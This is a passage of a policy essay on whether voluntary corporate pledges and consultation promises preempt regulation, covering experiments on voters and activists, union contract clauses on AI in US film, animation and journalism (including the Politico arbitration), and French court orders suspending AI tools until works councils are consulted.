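Industries have tried to use voluntary measures in this way. In 1995, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that six of the largest securities firms had agreed to tighten their own controls on derivatives sales to try to head off legal restrictions. The chemical industry's trade association set up a program called Responsible Care, and according to a 1990 account that Maxwell and colleagues cite, one member, Union Carbide, used it as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices. Neither case shows what lawmakers would have done without these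 measures.

Voluntary measures that cost money are hard to organize across an industry because each firm would rather let its competitors pay. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms acting separately can still preempt regulation, but under fewer conditions than firms that coordinate. Consultation promises cost little, so firms should have less reason to leave them to competitors, and a trade association might persuade every member to make one. People who might otherwise demand a law also appear to care whether participation is broad.

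### What the experiments found

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials. They told participants about companies' voluntary environmental programs and measured the effect on demand for government regulation. The regulations included bans on all plastic packaging for food and drinks and on neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that harm bees. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

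This is the most direct evidence for preemption, partly because the participants were activists and officials. Activists decide whether there will be a campaign and officials decide whether to act on it, while voters influence a law only indirectly. In the call center example, if either group changed its mind, that could be enough to bring the probability below 0.2.

Later work with the general public gives much weaker support. In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill report two randomized experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to be representative of the US population. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a label for corporate efforts of this kind. Both experiments used real companies' actions, and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

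The first concerned plastic waste. Only some participants learned about Coca-Cola's publicized pledges to reduce it. Separately, participants were told that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bottle deposit bill, told that it opposed the bill, or told nothing about its position. Coca-Cola has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others, so the researchers didn't have to deceive anyone. The pledges improved people's view of the company's morality and credibility. They had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill, and they did not make the company meaningfully better at persuading people for or against it.

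Kim and colleagues then tried to shift opinions as much as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that few people have firm views about and that had produced the largest effect in earlier experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. They described Walmart's efforts to limit the insecticides and added an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. They also gave every participant arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, or roughly 5 points when the researchers compared answers from the same people.

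The participants' beliefs suggest why the change was so small. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose regulation, and people who thought so tended to support regulation more. But those who read about the efforts were also more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with lower support. The two effects largely offset each other.

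Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which the whole industry joins the voluntary effort, which had produced preemption before. Support did not change detectably in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, it fell by less than 2 points, a result that was only marginally significant. In the call center example, a 2-point drop in public support would stop the campaign only if it reduced the chance of success by more than a third. That might happen in a very close referendum but seems unlikely in most legislatures.

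Dana and Nadler had earlier found that voluntary measures could increase support for a law, and that the effect depended on people's political orientation. In two studies, they examined how announcements of corporate changes, in areas such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, affected support for legislation requiring the same practices. They considered that an announcement might persuade people that companies were managing the problem and a law was unnecessary, or might alert them to a problem that needed one. Kim and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, mention a moderate increase in support in response to individual firms' commitments, particularly among conservatives. Possibly, people who usually distrust regulation are reassured when a large company shows that it can operate under the proposed rule.

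The number of firms that took part may explain some of the disagreement. One company's announcement doesn't bind its competitors, so a law could still change what they do, and the announcement may show that the law is practical. State lawmakers can build on such an example, as some did when they turned AI companies' voluntary safety policies into legal duties. If every company has joined, a law seems to add less. But the number of firms can't explain all of the disagreement, because Kim and colleagues found at most a small effect even when the whole industry took part.

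Prior opinions may also affect how people respond to a pledge. Someone who has thought about plastic waste for years is unlikely to change position after reading a company's pledge, while a reader new to neonicotinoids has little other information to rely on. This would fit the difference between the Coca-Cola and Walmart results, except that support rose on the less familiar issue, whereas a preemption theory predicts a fall.

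The studies also tested different people. Kim and colleagues did not test activists or officials, and they say their results show little about companies that lobby regulators directly or persuade activists to seek corporate changes instead of laws. Voluntary measures might therefore stop a campaign by affecting the few people who run it, even if they barely affect the public. The newer evidence does not fit the claim that voluntary measures generally turn voters against regulation. Preemption among activists and officials remains more plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

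These experiments all tested voluntary measures on environmental or animal welfare issues, not consultation promises. Participants read about companies that were changing their products or how they made them. A promise to hold meetings might reassure people less, because it changes nothing yet, or more, because people who expect a chance to object later may see no need to demand a rule now. The results for insecticides and plastic bottles don't show which is right.

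### Co-optation

Unlike a pledge about plastic waste, a consultation promise also brings critics into the organization. The sociologist Philip Selznick described the risks of this in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The US government had created the Authority in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the South, and its leaders said they worked through local institutions in the spirit of "grass-roots" democracy. Selznick called what he saw co-optation, which means taking outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

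Selznick distinguished between formal and informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, the organization gives outsiders a public role and some of the administrative work but keeps the power to decide. Local farmers' associations that helped run the Authority's fertilizer program had roughly this role. In informal co-optation, the organization gives real power to groups that could otherwise harm it, usually without publicizing it. For example, the Authority let the region's state agricultural colleges run much of its farm program. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers.

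Formal co-optation is the kind that could weaken a demand for limits on technology. Suppose the call center company invites two union officials to join an advisory board on call scoring. Even if they don't change their minds about it, confidentiality rules may keep them from briefing a legislator, and they may come to depend on the managers' goodwill for further information. When they later criticize the software, the company can answer that the union helped design the program.

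The usual reply is that people on the inside can gain influence as well as lose it, and Selznick's own evidence supports this. The colleges and their allies helped persuade the Authority to buy less land around its reservoirs for public use, and drew it into their disputes with other federal farm agencies, including one that assisted poor farmers. The Authority protected itself against a dangerous opponent by giving up some of its own aims.

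The groups that gained this influence were already strong when the Authority brought them in. The colleges had staff in the farming counties, and the Farm Bureau had allies in Congress. The Philadelphia residents whom Arnstein described were poorer, but they too had made a credible threat before they won their seats. The union officials on the advisory board would be in a similar position if the union could still campaign for a law and leave the board without losing anything it needed. If the company required the union to promise to stop campaigning in exchange for the seats, the union would give up its main source of influence before the first meeting.

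## What have American union contracts on AI secured through notice and consultation?

Unions have bargaining power that most groups seeking limits on technology lack, because their members can strike. American unions have used it to negotiate over AI in film, television, video games and journalism. Some of the resulting clauses only entitle employees to notice of a new tool, while others let them refuse it.

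These contracts cover few people. Unions represented 11.2 percent of US workers in 2025, and 4.4 percent of those in computer occupations, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). NewsGuild, a union of journalists, told Axios that 85 to 90 of its contracts had explicit AI provisions. Only about one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a survey cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights*. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) reviewed more than 500 union contracts from all industries and collected technology provisions, old and new, from more than 175 of them.

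### Consultation without a right to refuse

In 2023, the Directors Guild of America negotiated the first union agreement on generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video. It bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which represents the major studios. Studios could not use generative AI for creative elements of a production without consulting the guild's members, according to Reynolds in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*. Studios also had to meet with the guild twice a year to discuss AI. Directors who opposed the deal pointed out that a studio only had to "consult" them and could then overrule them. The deal also did not restrict the use of their films to train AI systems.

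The directors won one substantive standard, which required studios to assign directors' duties to a person and stated that generative AI was not a person. A studio therefore could not replace a director with software, though it could still reject the director's advice about AI. Reynolds suggests that the directors accepted weaker language on other points because AI threatened their jobs less than those of writers and actors. The writers won the right to decline to use generative AI in their writing after a 148-day strike. The directors did not strike, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the strike from that of the writers' greater worry about AI.

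Animators got less protection than the writers. The Animation Guild represents more than 6,000 artists, technicians, writers and production workers. In November 2024, it reached a tentative deal that required producers to notify employees if a project would use generative AI. Employees could then ask for a consultation about alternatives. Under the deal, work done with AI remained covered by the union contract, and using AI did not reduce anyone's pay or credit. However, animators gained no power to refuse to use AI, as TheWrap reported in *Animation Guild Executive Board Defends Hollywood Deal Amid Frustrations From Committee Members*.

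Three members of the Animation Guild's negotiations committee said they would vote against the deal. One of them, the film director Mike Rianda, wrote that studios could still force animators to use AI, replace them with it, or hand them its output to finish on any timeline. He also objected that the deal set no minimum crew sizes. Another, the writer Kelly Lynne D'Angelo, argued that a "no" vote could give the guild leverage to win more, but conceded that the guild might lose some of what it had already negotiated. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Animation Guild board defends contract deal as some members critique AI terms*, a rejection would have sent the guild back to the studios, with a strike authorization vote possible if those talks failed.

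The guild's executive board replied that more than 90 percent of the negotiating team supported the deal, and that larger unions with more leverage had not solved the problem through their contracts. On its contract website, the guild said that producers would never have agreed to ban generative AI, and that a ban would have sent the work to non-union companies. Members later ratified the deal.

The board's point about non-union work depends on what it costs a studio to leave. Suppose AI tools would save a studio $5 million on a film, while moving the work to a non-union company would cost it $2 million. If the union contract banned the tools, the studio would move the work and come out $3 million ahead. It would also leave over any milder restriction that cost it more than $2 million. Under these assumptions, animators who won a ban by striking could lose their work on the film.

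The guild's leverage can grow if more animation companies unionize, because a studio then has fewer places to send the work. Nearly 1,000 animation professionals from a dozen studios gained clearance to unionize under the guild between December 2021 and December 2023. The board named further organizing among the longer-term answers to AI, along with government regulation. The dissenters and the board therefore disagreed partly about timing. D'Angelo wanted to test the guild's leverage in 2024, while the board wanted to increase it first.

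### The Sony agreement

The following year, Sony Pictures Animation made its own three-year agreement with IATSE, the Animation Guild's parent union. The Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement of September 24, 2025* (2025) has two sets of rules that bear on AI. The general rules on technology refer to a 1965 agreement and to gaps in employment during the early 1960s, so some of the language probably dates from that period. These rules give the employer an "unrestricted right to make technological changes" and exclude that right from grievance and arbitration.

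Under these general rules, the employer must give the union written notice of a substantial change "as soon as practicable," but there is no minimum period between the notice and the arrival of the new equipment. An employee who permanently loses a job to the change may get retraining or displacement pay. Displacement pay is three weeks' pay after five to nine qualifying years of work.

The employer alone decides whether to use new equipment, but the union has more influence over what the remaining jobs pay. If the equipment substantially changes the skills a job needs, either side can ask to negotiate a new rate. If they have not agreed after 30 days, either can start a process that leads to arbitration, where an outsider can set the rate. Any increase applies from the day an employee first did the changed work.

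The newer rules, which deal specifically with AI, let Sony require employees to use any AI system. An employee told to use one can ask for a consultation and suggest alternatives, but only "provided that the requirements of production allow time for the consultation." Animation often runs on tight schedules, so this exception could matter. Sony must give advance written notice to employees who might have to use generative AI, and must tell a writer if material it supplies as the basis for a script was generated by AI.

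The union can also ask for a meeting every six months, where Sony must identify significant AI technologies that it uses "or intends to use" and that may affect employees. The union may learn of a plan earlier through these meetings than through the notice rule. However, it can send at most eight people, and each must sign a confidentiality agreement, which may keep them from alerting outside allies.

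Unlike the general right to change technology, the AI rules are open to arbitration. An arbitrator who finds a violation can award money but has "no authority to prohibit or restrict the use of any AI System." To win money, an animator whom Sony refused to consult would have to show how much they lost as a result, which means estimating what Sony would have done after hearing the alternatives. Because Sony was free to reject them all, an arbitrator might put the loss at little or nothing.

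The same agreement also requires Sony to get an employee's consent, in a separately signed or initialed statement, before scanning their face or voice for use in a film. Sony must describe the intended use, and it cannot make consent a condition of employment or punish a refusal. Nor may Sony make employees hand over their prompts, the instructions they type into AI systems, in a way that displaces anyone the agreement covers.

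Bargaining power may explain why animators can refuse to be scanned but can't refuse a drawing tool. A studio that wants a particular employee's voice can get it only from that employee, but it can find someone else to operate the tool.

### Bargaining over a decision and over its effects

Sony also acknowledges in its AI rules a duty to negotiate with the union, if the union asks, about the "impact" of AI on employees "as required by law." The wording follows a distinction in US labor law between bargaining over a decision and bargaining over its effects.

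The leading case is First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB (1981). A company that cleaned nursing homes ended its contract with one of them after a dispute over its fee, and dismissed the employees who worked there without first bargaining with their union. The Supreme Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over its decision to stop serving the home, even though the decision eliminated jobs. The company still had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, early enough for the talks to be meaningful. For decisions of this kind, the Court weighed the benefit of bargaining to labor relations against the burden on the business. It expressly left automation for future cases to consider on their own facts.

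In the call center example, bargaining over the decision would cover whether to introduce call scoring. Bargaining over the effects would treat the software's introduction as settled and cover matters such as retraining, severance and the right to hear a recording before a disciplinary meeting.

Talks about effects can still influence the decision if the settlement makes it expensive enough. Suppose the company could save $3 million by replacing some employees with software. If the union wins $1 million in severance, the employees are better off, but the company still goes ahead. Only a settlement above $3 million would make the project unprofitable. Since the employer can impose its last offer at impasse, the union would need some other source of pressure to win that much.

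Contract wording matters more because the law is unclear on whether employers must bargain over automation. Sony's agreement settles the question in advance in the employer's favor. The contract at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, is more favorable to workers. It requires management to notify the union and negotiate before deploying new AI tools, according to Axios. It also requires AI to support workers instead of replacing them. Because the company has already agreed to bargain, the union does not have to persuade the NLRB that deploying a new tool requires bargaining.

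### Three strengths of promise in one contract

SAG-AFTRA, the main union for American screen actors, reached an agreement with the studios in May 2026 that treats some uses of AI very differently from others. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms. A digital replica is a computer-generated copy of a particular actor. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated figure that looks like a real person but is not recognizable as anyone in particular and is not voiced by a human.

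| Use of AI | What the producer must do | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing performances to train an outside company's public AI system | Notify the union and, if asked, discuss the license | The producer can keep the license |
| Putting a synthetic performer in a human role | Notify the union, bargain, and meet a test of "significant additional value" | The producer risks damages in arbitration |
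| Using a digital replica to dub an actor into another language | Obtain the actor's consent | The producer cannot use the replica |

The duty to discuss training licenses is narrow and weak. It applies only when an unaffiliated company pays the producer and the performances will train a publicly and commercially available generative AI system. A studio that trained a private system on its own films would not have this duty. The discussion, held under confidentiality agreements, may cover payment to actors, but the producer does not have to pay them.

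The studios had agreed in an earlier contract to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic performer. The 2026 agreement adds a substantive standard. Producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, compared with what a digital replica of a real actor could do. This wording leaves room for dispute, since a producer might argue, for example, that a lower budget counts as such value.

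If a producer violates these terms, the union can seek damages that are not limited to what an actor would have earned in the role. This matters more than it may seem. Suppose an actor would cost $100,000 and a synthetic performer $20,000, so that the producer would save $80,000. If the union has a 50 percent chance of winning and damages cannot exceed the actor's pay, the producer expects to lose

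0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000,

and still comes out $30,000 ahead. To remove the incentive, damages would have to reach at least $160,000, which the 2026 wording allows an arbitrator to consider. But a producer who wants a synthetic performer badly enough may still decide to pay.

A clause can change substantially from one contract to the next, as the one on dubbing did. Producers could previously use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking. Under the new agreement, they must ask first for productions that begin shooting on or after July 1, 2027. Earlier productions stay under the old rule.

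An individual's consent can mean less than it appears to if the employer asks for it when refusing is hard. During the 2023 talks, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, complained that studios wanted actors to sign away rights to their likeness on the first day of work, when they had little power to refuse. He called this "fictional consent," Reynolds reported. A similar problem could arise in dubbing if producers ask for consent while an actor is still hoping to get the part. Sony's rule on scanning addresses this by forbidding the employer to make consent a condition of employment.

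The 2026 agreement also protects the actors' ability to strike. Producers may not use an actor's digital replica during a strike if that use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* described this as a ban on replacing striking performers with their replicas. Without this ban, a studio could have kept filming with replicas of striking actors, and the union would have had less power to negotiate its other clauses.

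### What the writers and directors added in 2026

The writers' 2026 contract keeps the 2023 protections and adds a duty much like the weakest one in the actors' agreement. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the union in writing. The union can then ask to discuss the license, including any payment for writers, according to a summary by the Writers Guild of America. The directors also obtained disclosure terms for training licenses, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by the law firm Jackson Lewis.

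Unions had wanted a share of the revenue from public AI models. TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details* reported that the studios refused, arguing that they had not yet earned real income from licensing to AI companies and did not want to negotiate over hypothetical deals. A partnership between Disney and OpenAI had ended earlier in the year, after OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora.

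The notice clauses could eventually weaken that argument. If studios begin to earn substantial sums from training licenses, the unions will have a record of the deals when they next negotiate. But they will have to wait, because the writers' contract lasts until May 1, 2030, and the actors' until June 30, 2030. The directors also agreed to four years instead of the usual three. According to TheWrap, the studios offered more generous terms in some areas to get the longer contracts. The extra year delays the unions' next round of demands over AI, which may have changed a great deal by then.

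The directors' 2026 agreement gives them control over any AI-generated footage created for their projects, which goes considerably further than the consultation they won in 2023. Studios must also tell directors, while negotiating to hire them, whether and how a project will use AI, so a director who objects can turn the job down or ask for different terms before signing.

The directors evidently kept demanding something stronger after they got their earlier consultation clause, contrary to what the preemption argument might suggest. The actors likewise turned a requirement for notice and bargaining over synthetic performers into a rule with a substantive test. It is less clear whether the earlier clauses helped. Regular meetings may have shown the unions where they needed more protection, but AI also improved between the two rounds of bargaining, and the studios had their own reason to make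 concessions.

### The Politico arbitration

The fullest record of an American AI clause in use comes from Politico, a US politics news organization owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication, E&E News, formed the PEN Guild, a union within NewsGuild. They reached a three-year first contract in 2024 after 20 months of negotiations, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*.

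Politico's union contract required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also put substantive conditions on any use of AI in newsgathering, which had to comply with the company's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

Politico introduced the first of the disputed tools, Live Summaries, within months. It used AI to cover the Democratic National Convention live in August 2024, and later the vice presidential debate. One summary misattributed political actions and used the phrase "criminal migrants," which the newsroom's style guide prohibited. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), the company removed the errors without following its usual correction procedure. The union filed its first grievances in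 August 2024.

The second tool, Report Builder, went live in March 2025, during the dispute. It let paying subscribers generate Politico-branded reports on policy subjects. One report treated *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as current law. It also made up lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

At the arbitration hearing on July 11, 2025, Politico's management argued that the newsroom's editorial standards did not apply to Report Builder. Deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that the tool was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. When asked whether Politico would publish some of the faulty output as articles, Schatz said no (Roush 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*).

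MediaPost's *AI Fail*, a column about the hearing, called Schatz's distinction between a report and an article reasonable but questioned whether readers would trust a news organization that sold such reports. A more serious flaw in the defense is that if a tool is exempt from the oversight requirement because no editor reviews it, a company can avoid the requirement by leaving editors out.

The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had failed to give notice or an opportunity to bargain over either tool. Politico had posted Live Summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing, and had let Report Builder produce 500-word reports with "glaring errors" and no editorial review. The arbitrator wrote that AI was clearly better for speed,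 but that as Politico had used it, it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" in accuracy and accountability.

This is the winning side's summary, but management did not publicly dispute it. In a statement to staff, chief executive Goli Sheikholeslami and global editor-in-chief John Harris said they respected the decision and would honor their commitments under the contract. They also wrote that the media landscape was changing and that "we must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*).

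After the ruling, the two sides spent months negotiating a remedy, and in May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries. NewsGuild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that neither product would be available again.

### Why Politico gave up the tools

This result cannot be credited to the notice clause alone. The contract also required bargaining and human oversight, and each of the three requirements would have led to a different outcome on its own. It did not require the union's consent, although Axios wrote that management had introduced the tools "without the union's permission."

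If the contract had required only notice and bargaining, the arbitrator could still have found a violation, because Politico did neither. But the company could then have given 60 days' notice, bargained in good faith and, if the talks reached an impasse, launched the same tools again. It might have corrected some errors during the process, especially if the journalists had shown it examples, but the duty to bargain would not have required it to have an editor read the reports.

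The oversight requirement was harder to satisfy because Report Builder was useful for writing reports on demand, and subscribers would have had to wait for an editor to check each one. If they had requested 1,000 reports a month and each check had taken 30 minutes, Politico would have had to pay for 500 hours of editing a month, roughly the work of three full-time employees. A company might well prefer to close the product under those conditions.

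The arbitrator's remarks about accuracy support the same conclusion, since whether AI can match human work has no bearing on whether Politico sent a notice. The notice clause probably still helped the union. Proving that a company launched a tool without telling anyone is easier than proving that its oversight was inadequate, so the union would have had a strong claim even if the arbitrator had accepted the argument that Report Builder was outside the newsroom. The duty to bargain also gave the union a recognized role in deciding what should happen to the tools.

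Politico might have closed Report Builder for reasons other than the contract. A tool that invents facts can embarrass a news organization, and subscribers may not have found it useful. These reasons are less likely to be the whole explanation given how management behaved. The company launched Report Builder after the union had objected to Live Summaries, and defended the tool at a hearing despite its known errors. Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, had also urged employees to use AI in all their work. Without the contract, Politico would probably have kept the tool longer, perhaps with improvements. In that sense the contract constrained the company, though only through the combination of its clauses.

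Politico's contract let the union punish a violation afterward, but the grievance procedure did not keep the AI tools offline during the dispute. Politico had already used Live Summaries at two major political events when the arbitrator ruled, and Report Builder went live 14 months before the company agreed to close it. European works councils, by contrast, have sometimes persuaded courts to halt a rollout until the employer has consulted them.

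Wang (2025), in *December 4, 2025*, called the Politico ruling one of the first to consider whether negotiated AI protections in journalism are enforceable. It will not necessarily help other unions, because an arbitrator interprets one contract and generally does not bind other arbitrators. A newsroom union whose contract promises only notice could cite the ruling to show that notice is enforceable, but not to require human editing.

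Journalists elsewhere have asked for more than notice. The union at ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, wanted to protect members from discipline if they refused to use an AI tool because they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow their work or violate the company's ethical guidelines. Poynter reported in 2026 that ProPublica had not agreed to give the union a say in how and when the newsroom introduced AI.

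The Idaho NewsGuild persuaded the newspaper chain McClatchy to accept draft language stating that generative AI would not gather news, such as by interviewing sources. The company refused to write an AI ethics policy into the contract or to set a policy for correcting errors in AI-generated work, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Under the draft language, an arbitrator could rule on whether software had interviewed a source. But if McClatchy published an inaccurate AI-written article, the union would lack the contractual standard that helped the journalists at Politico.

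## What happens when a court can halt a technology until workers have been consulted?

The grievance procedure at Politico left the disputed AI tools online for months. French law lets employees stop a tool sooner. If an employer introduces AI without consulting its works council (CSE), a judge can suspend the tool until the consultation is over. The employer may then reject the council's advice and switch the tool back on. French courts have ordered several such suspensions since February 2025. Staff representatives at the publisher Infopro Digital have described what happened after the consultation there ended.

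### The French procedure

The duty applies to companies with at least 50 employees. The Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026), an emergency order from a court near Paris, quotes the main provisions of the Labor Code. A company must consult its council about introducing new technology and any other major change to health, safety or working conditions. It must also consult before deciding to monitor employees' activity by any means. The invented call center would therefore have to consult about call scoring on at least two grounds.

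Consultation has to come before the decision. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) summarizes how French courts apply this rule. A commitment by management counts as a decision once it is firm enough to affect how the company runs, even if the details are not settled. If a complex project involves several decisions, the employer has to consult before each one. In principle, this prevents the late notice that Dhaliwal found at the ports.

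The employer must give the council precise written information, enough time to study it, and a reasoned reply to its comments. If the council considers the information inadequate, it can ask a court to order the employer to provide what is missing. The Labor Code also lets the council appoint an expert when the employer introduces new technology. The employer normally pays 80 percent of the expert's fee and the council pays the rest.

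Unless the council and the employer agree on another period, the council has one month to give its opinion. It has two months if it appoints an expert, and three if experts are advising both a central council and local ones. If the council gives no opinion by the deadline, the law treats it as having given a negative one, and the employer can proceed. Going to court over missing information does not suspend the deadline, although a judge can extend it if the council had particular difficulty getting the information.

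These deadlines limit the council's bargaining power. It can offer to give its opinion early in return for concessions, but it cannot hold up a project indefinitely by refusing to give one. The employer has to explain what it did with the council's advice, but it can choose not to act on it.

An employer that skips the procedure risks a longer delay. An emergency judge can end a "manifestly unlawful disturbance," which includes an obvious failure to consult. The judge can order the employer to open a consultation, suspend the technology until it ends, and set a penalty for each day the employer disobeys. France's highest court for labor disputes, the Cour de cassation, confirmed these powers in November 2024. In its guide to AI for works councils, the union federation Solidaires describes mandatory consultation as a central lever.

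### When is a trial a deployment?

Employers often want to test a tool before consulting workers. An article in Semaine sociale Lamy (2025), a French employment law journal, discussed whether a simple experiment with AI requires prior consultation. Courts have ruled differently depending on the experiment.

In January 2024, a company told its works council about several new AI applications but refused to consult on them. The council sued in June, and the company opened a consultation in September. In November the council went back to court because it said the company was already using the applications. The company replied that it was still testing them. On February 14, 2025, the court in Nanterre ruled that the testing was a first deployment and suspended the applications until the consultation closed. The law firm CMS recounts the case in *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*.

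A year later, on February 10, 2026, the court in Paris accepted a similar defense for Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant. The employer had planned a four-month trial for volunteers. Its council claimed that this was a major change to working conditions and appointed an expert. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that the judge rejected the claim because the employer had not yet decided to deploy the assistant and the likely effects on employees were too limited or too speculative. The assistant was not meant for particular tasks or jobs, and the judge did not accept that higher productivity was a health risk in itself.

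The two rulings are compatible if a trial has a fixed end and the employer is really prepared to abandon the tool, which is hard for outsiders to check. After four months, employees may have reorganized their work around an assistant, so that even people who would have opposed it at the start would lose something if it were dropped. CMS acknowledges that a council could demand consultation if a trial went on so long that the tool's adoption was effectively settled.

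The Copilot ruling also creates a problem of evidence. A council may need an expert to find out how a tool will affect employees' jobs, but it may have to show a likely effect before it can appoint one. Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who writes for CMS, defends this order in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. He argues that a council must first identify a foreseeable risk, because an expert's report cannot retroactively justify a consultation that began before any risk was identified. This would protect companies from having to consult about every minor software purchase. But it leaves employees to show a tool's likely effects when they usually know less about it than the company that chose it.

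### When is AI a new technology?

The public broadcaster France Télévisions won in court over one tool and lost over another. In March 2025 it upgraded Raiponse, a chatbot that answered employees' questions about human resources. It had already consulted its central council about the first version. The new version used a large language model, but the Paris judge found that the upgrade mainly let the chatbot cover more topics, so the broadcaster did not have to consult the council again.

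The second tool, MedIAGen, gave employees secure access to generative AI and let them build assistants to automate everyday tasks. About 800 people had used it since the spring of 2024, and the broadcaster wanted to offer it to everyone. The broadcaster argued that the tool was only a gateway to products already on the market, and that nobody had to use it. The judge accepted that its effects on jobs were not yet known, but held that potential effects were enough to require consultation. On September 2, 2025, she gave the broadcaster 15 days to open a consultation and suspend the rollout, with a penalty of €1,500 a day if it failed to do either. Because the consultation had not started, she refused to order the broadcaster to hand over a long list of documents the council wanted, including studies of the effects on workload and employment.

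Loiseau objected that this ruling rested on a mere suspicion of risk. He also argued that a judge should suspend a tool already in use only if the company can still change how it uses the tool in response to the council's opinion. Software usually meets this condition more easily than an office move does, because a company can turn software off or reconfigure it.

At CS Group, an information technology company with 2,241 employees, the court in Nanterre gave more weight to how managers would use a tool than to the technology. Two of the company's business units had used the software Whoz to record employees' skills and produce résumés. When the license was about to expire, the company chose Napta and Cornerstone Skills to replace it. The judge agreed that Whoz already contained AI and that the new tools did not appear to do substantially more. But the company planned to extend them to all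 employees and use their data in annual reviews, which it had not done with Whoz. On January 29, 2026, the judge ordered the company to consult and to suspend both tools in the meantime.

CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* criticizes the reasoning in some of these orders as legally debatable, since a court can now find a "new technology" where the technology is much the same as before. But the ruling addresses a change that matters more to employees, which is how the technology is used, as when a manager starts consulting a résumé database during performance reviews.

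In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal also took a broad view of what counts as new technology. The case involved a specialist media company that had set an internal policy on its journalists' use of ChatGPT and built its own editorial assistant. According to *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026), a note by the employment law firm Flichy Grangé, the court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere. The court reached this view even though some employees had already tried AI tools on their own. It suspended the tools until the company finished consulting.

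### How strong is a suspension?

CS Group would have saved time by consulting its central council when the council asked for a consultation and an expert on September 17, 2025. If the company had agreed that day, the consultation would have ended by mid-December even if it had taken the full three months allowed. The company held back the tools while it waited for a ruling, which came at the end of January, and it still had to consult after that.

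The penalty itself was small. CS Group risked €500 a day for failing to open the consultation and another €500 for failing to suspend the tools. Each penalty would start a month after the company formally received the order and run for at most 90 days. The most it could owe was

2 × €500 × 90 = €90,000,

or about €40 per employee. A company that valued a tool highly enough could afford this, although open defiance of a court would invite further orders. The threat of a halt probably has more force than the fine, for the reasons given in the earlier calculation of delay costs.

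A suspension can also come late. The France Télévisions council sued in May 2025, but MedIAGen's 800 users could keep using it until September. Some unions press the employer without waiting for a court. On September 30, 2026, the CFE-CGC union at RATP, the Paris public transport operator, filed a "social alarm," a formal step that comes before a strike notice there. According to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026), the union accused the company of introducing AI without consulting employees' representatives.

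Councils obtained a delay and a hearing through the orders at CS Group, France Télévisions and the unnamed company in Nanterre. The orders are not evidence that any tool changed, because judges issue them before the employer has heard the council's opinion.

### What happened at Infopro

Infopro Digital publishes trade magazines, including *L'Usine nouvelle* and *Le Moniteur*. For more than a year it ran working groups on generative AI and gave employees AI tools without consulting the works councils of two subsidiaries, Gisi and Groupe Moniteur. According to the councils' account in *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*, published by the journalists' union SNJ, management maintained that generative AI was not a new technology and would not affect jobs or the organization of work.

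The court in Créteil disagreed on July 15, 2025. It ordered Infopro to suspend its AI tools until it had consulted both councils, on penalty of €1,000 a day, and awarded each council €5,000 in damages. However, the court let the working groups continue, as CMS's *L'IA suspendue* notes. Infopro could therefore keep planning how to use AI before it had completed the consultation.

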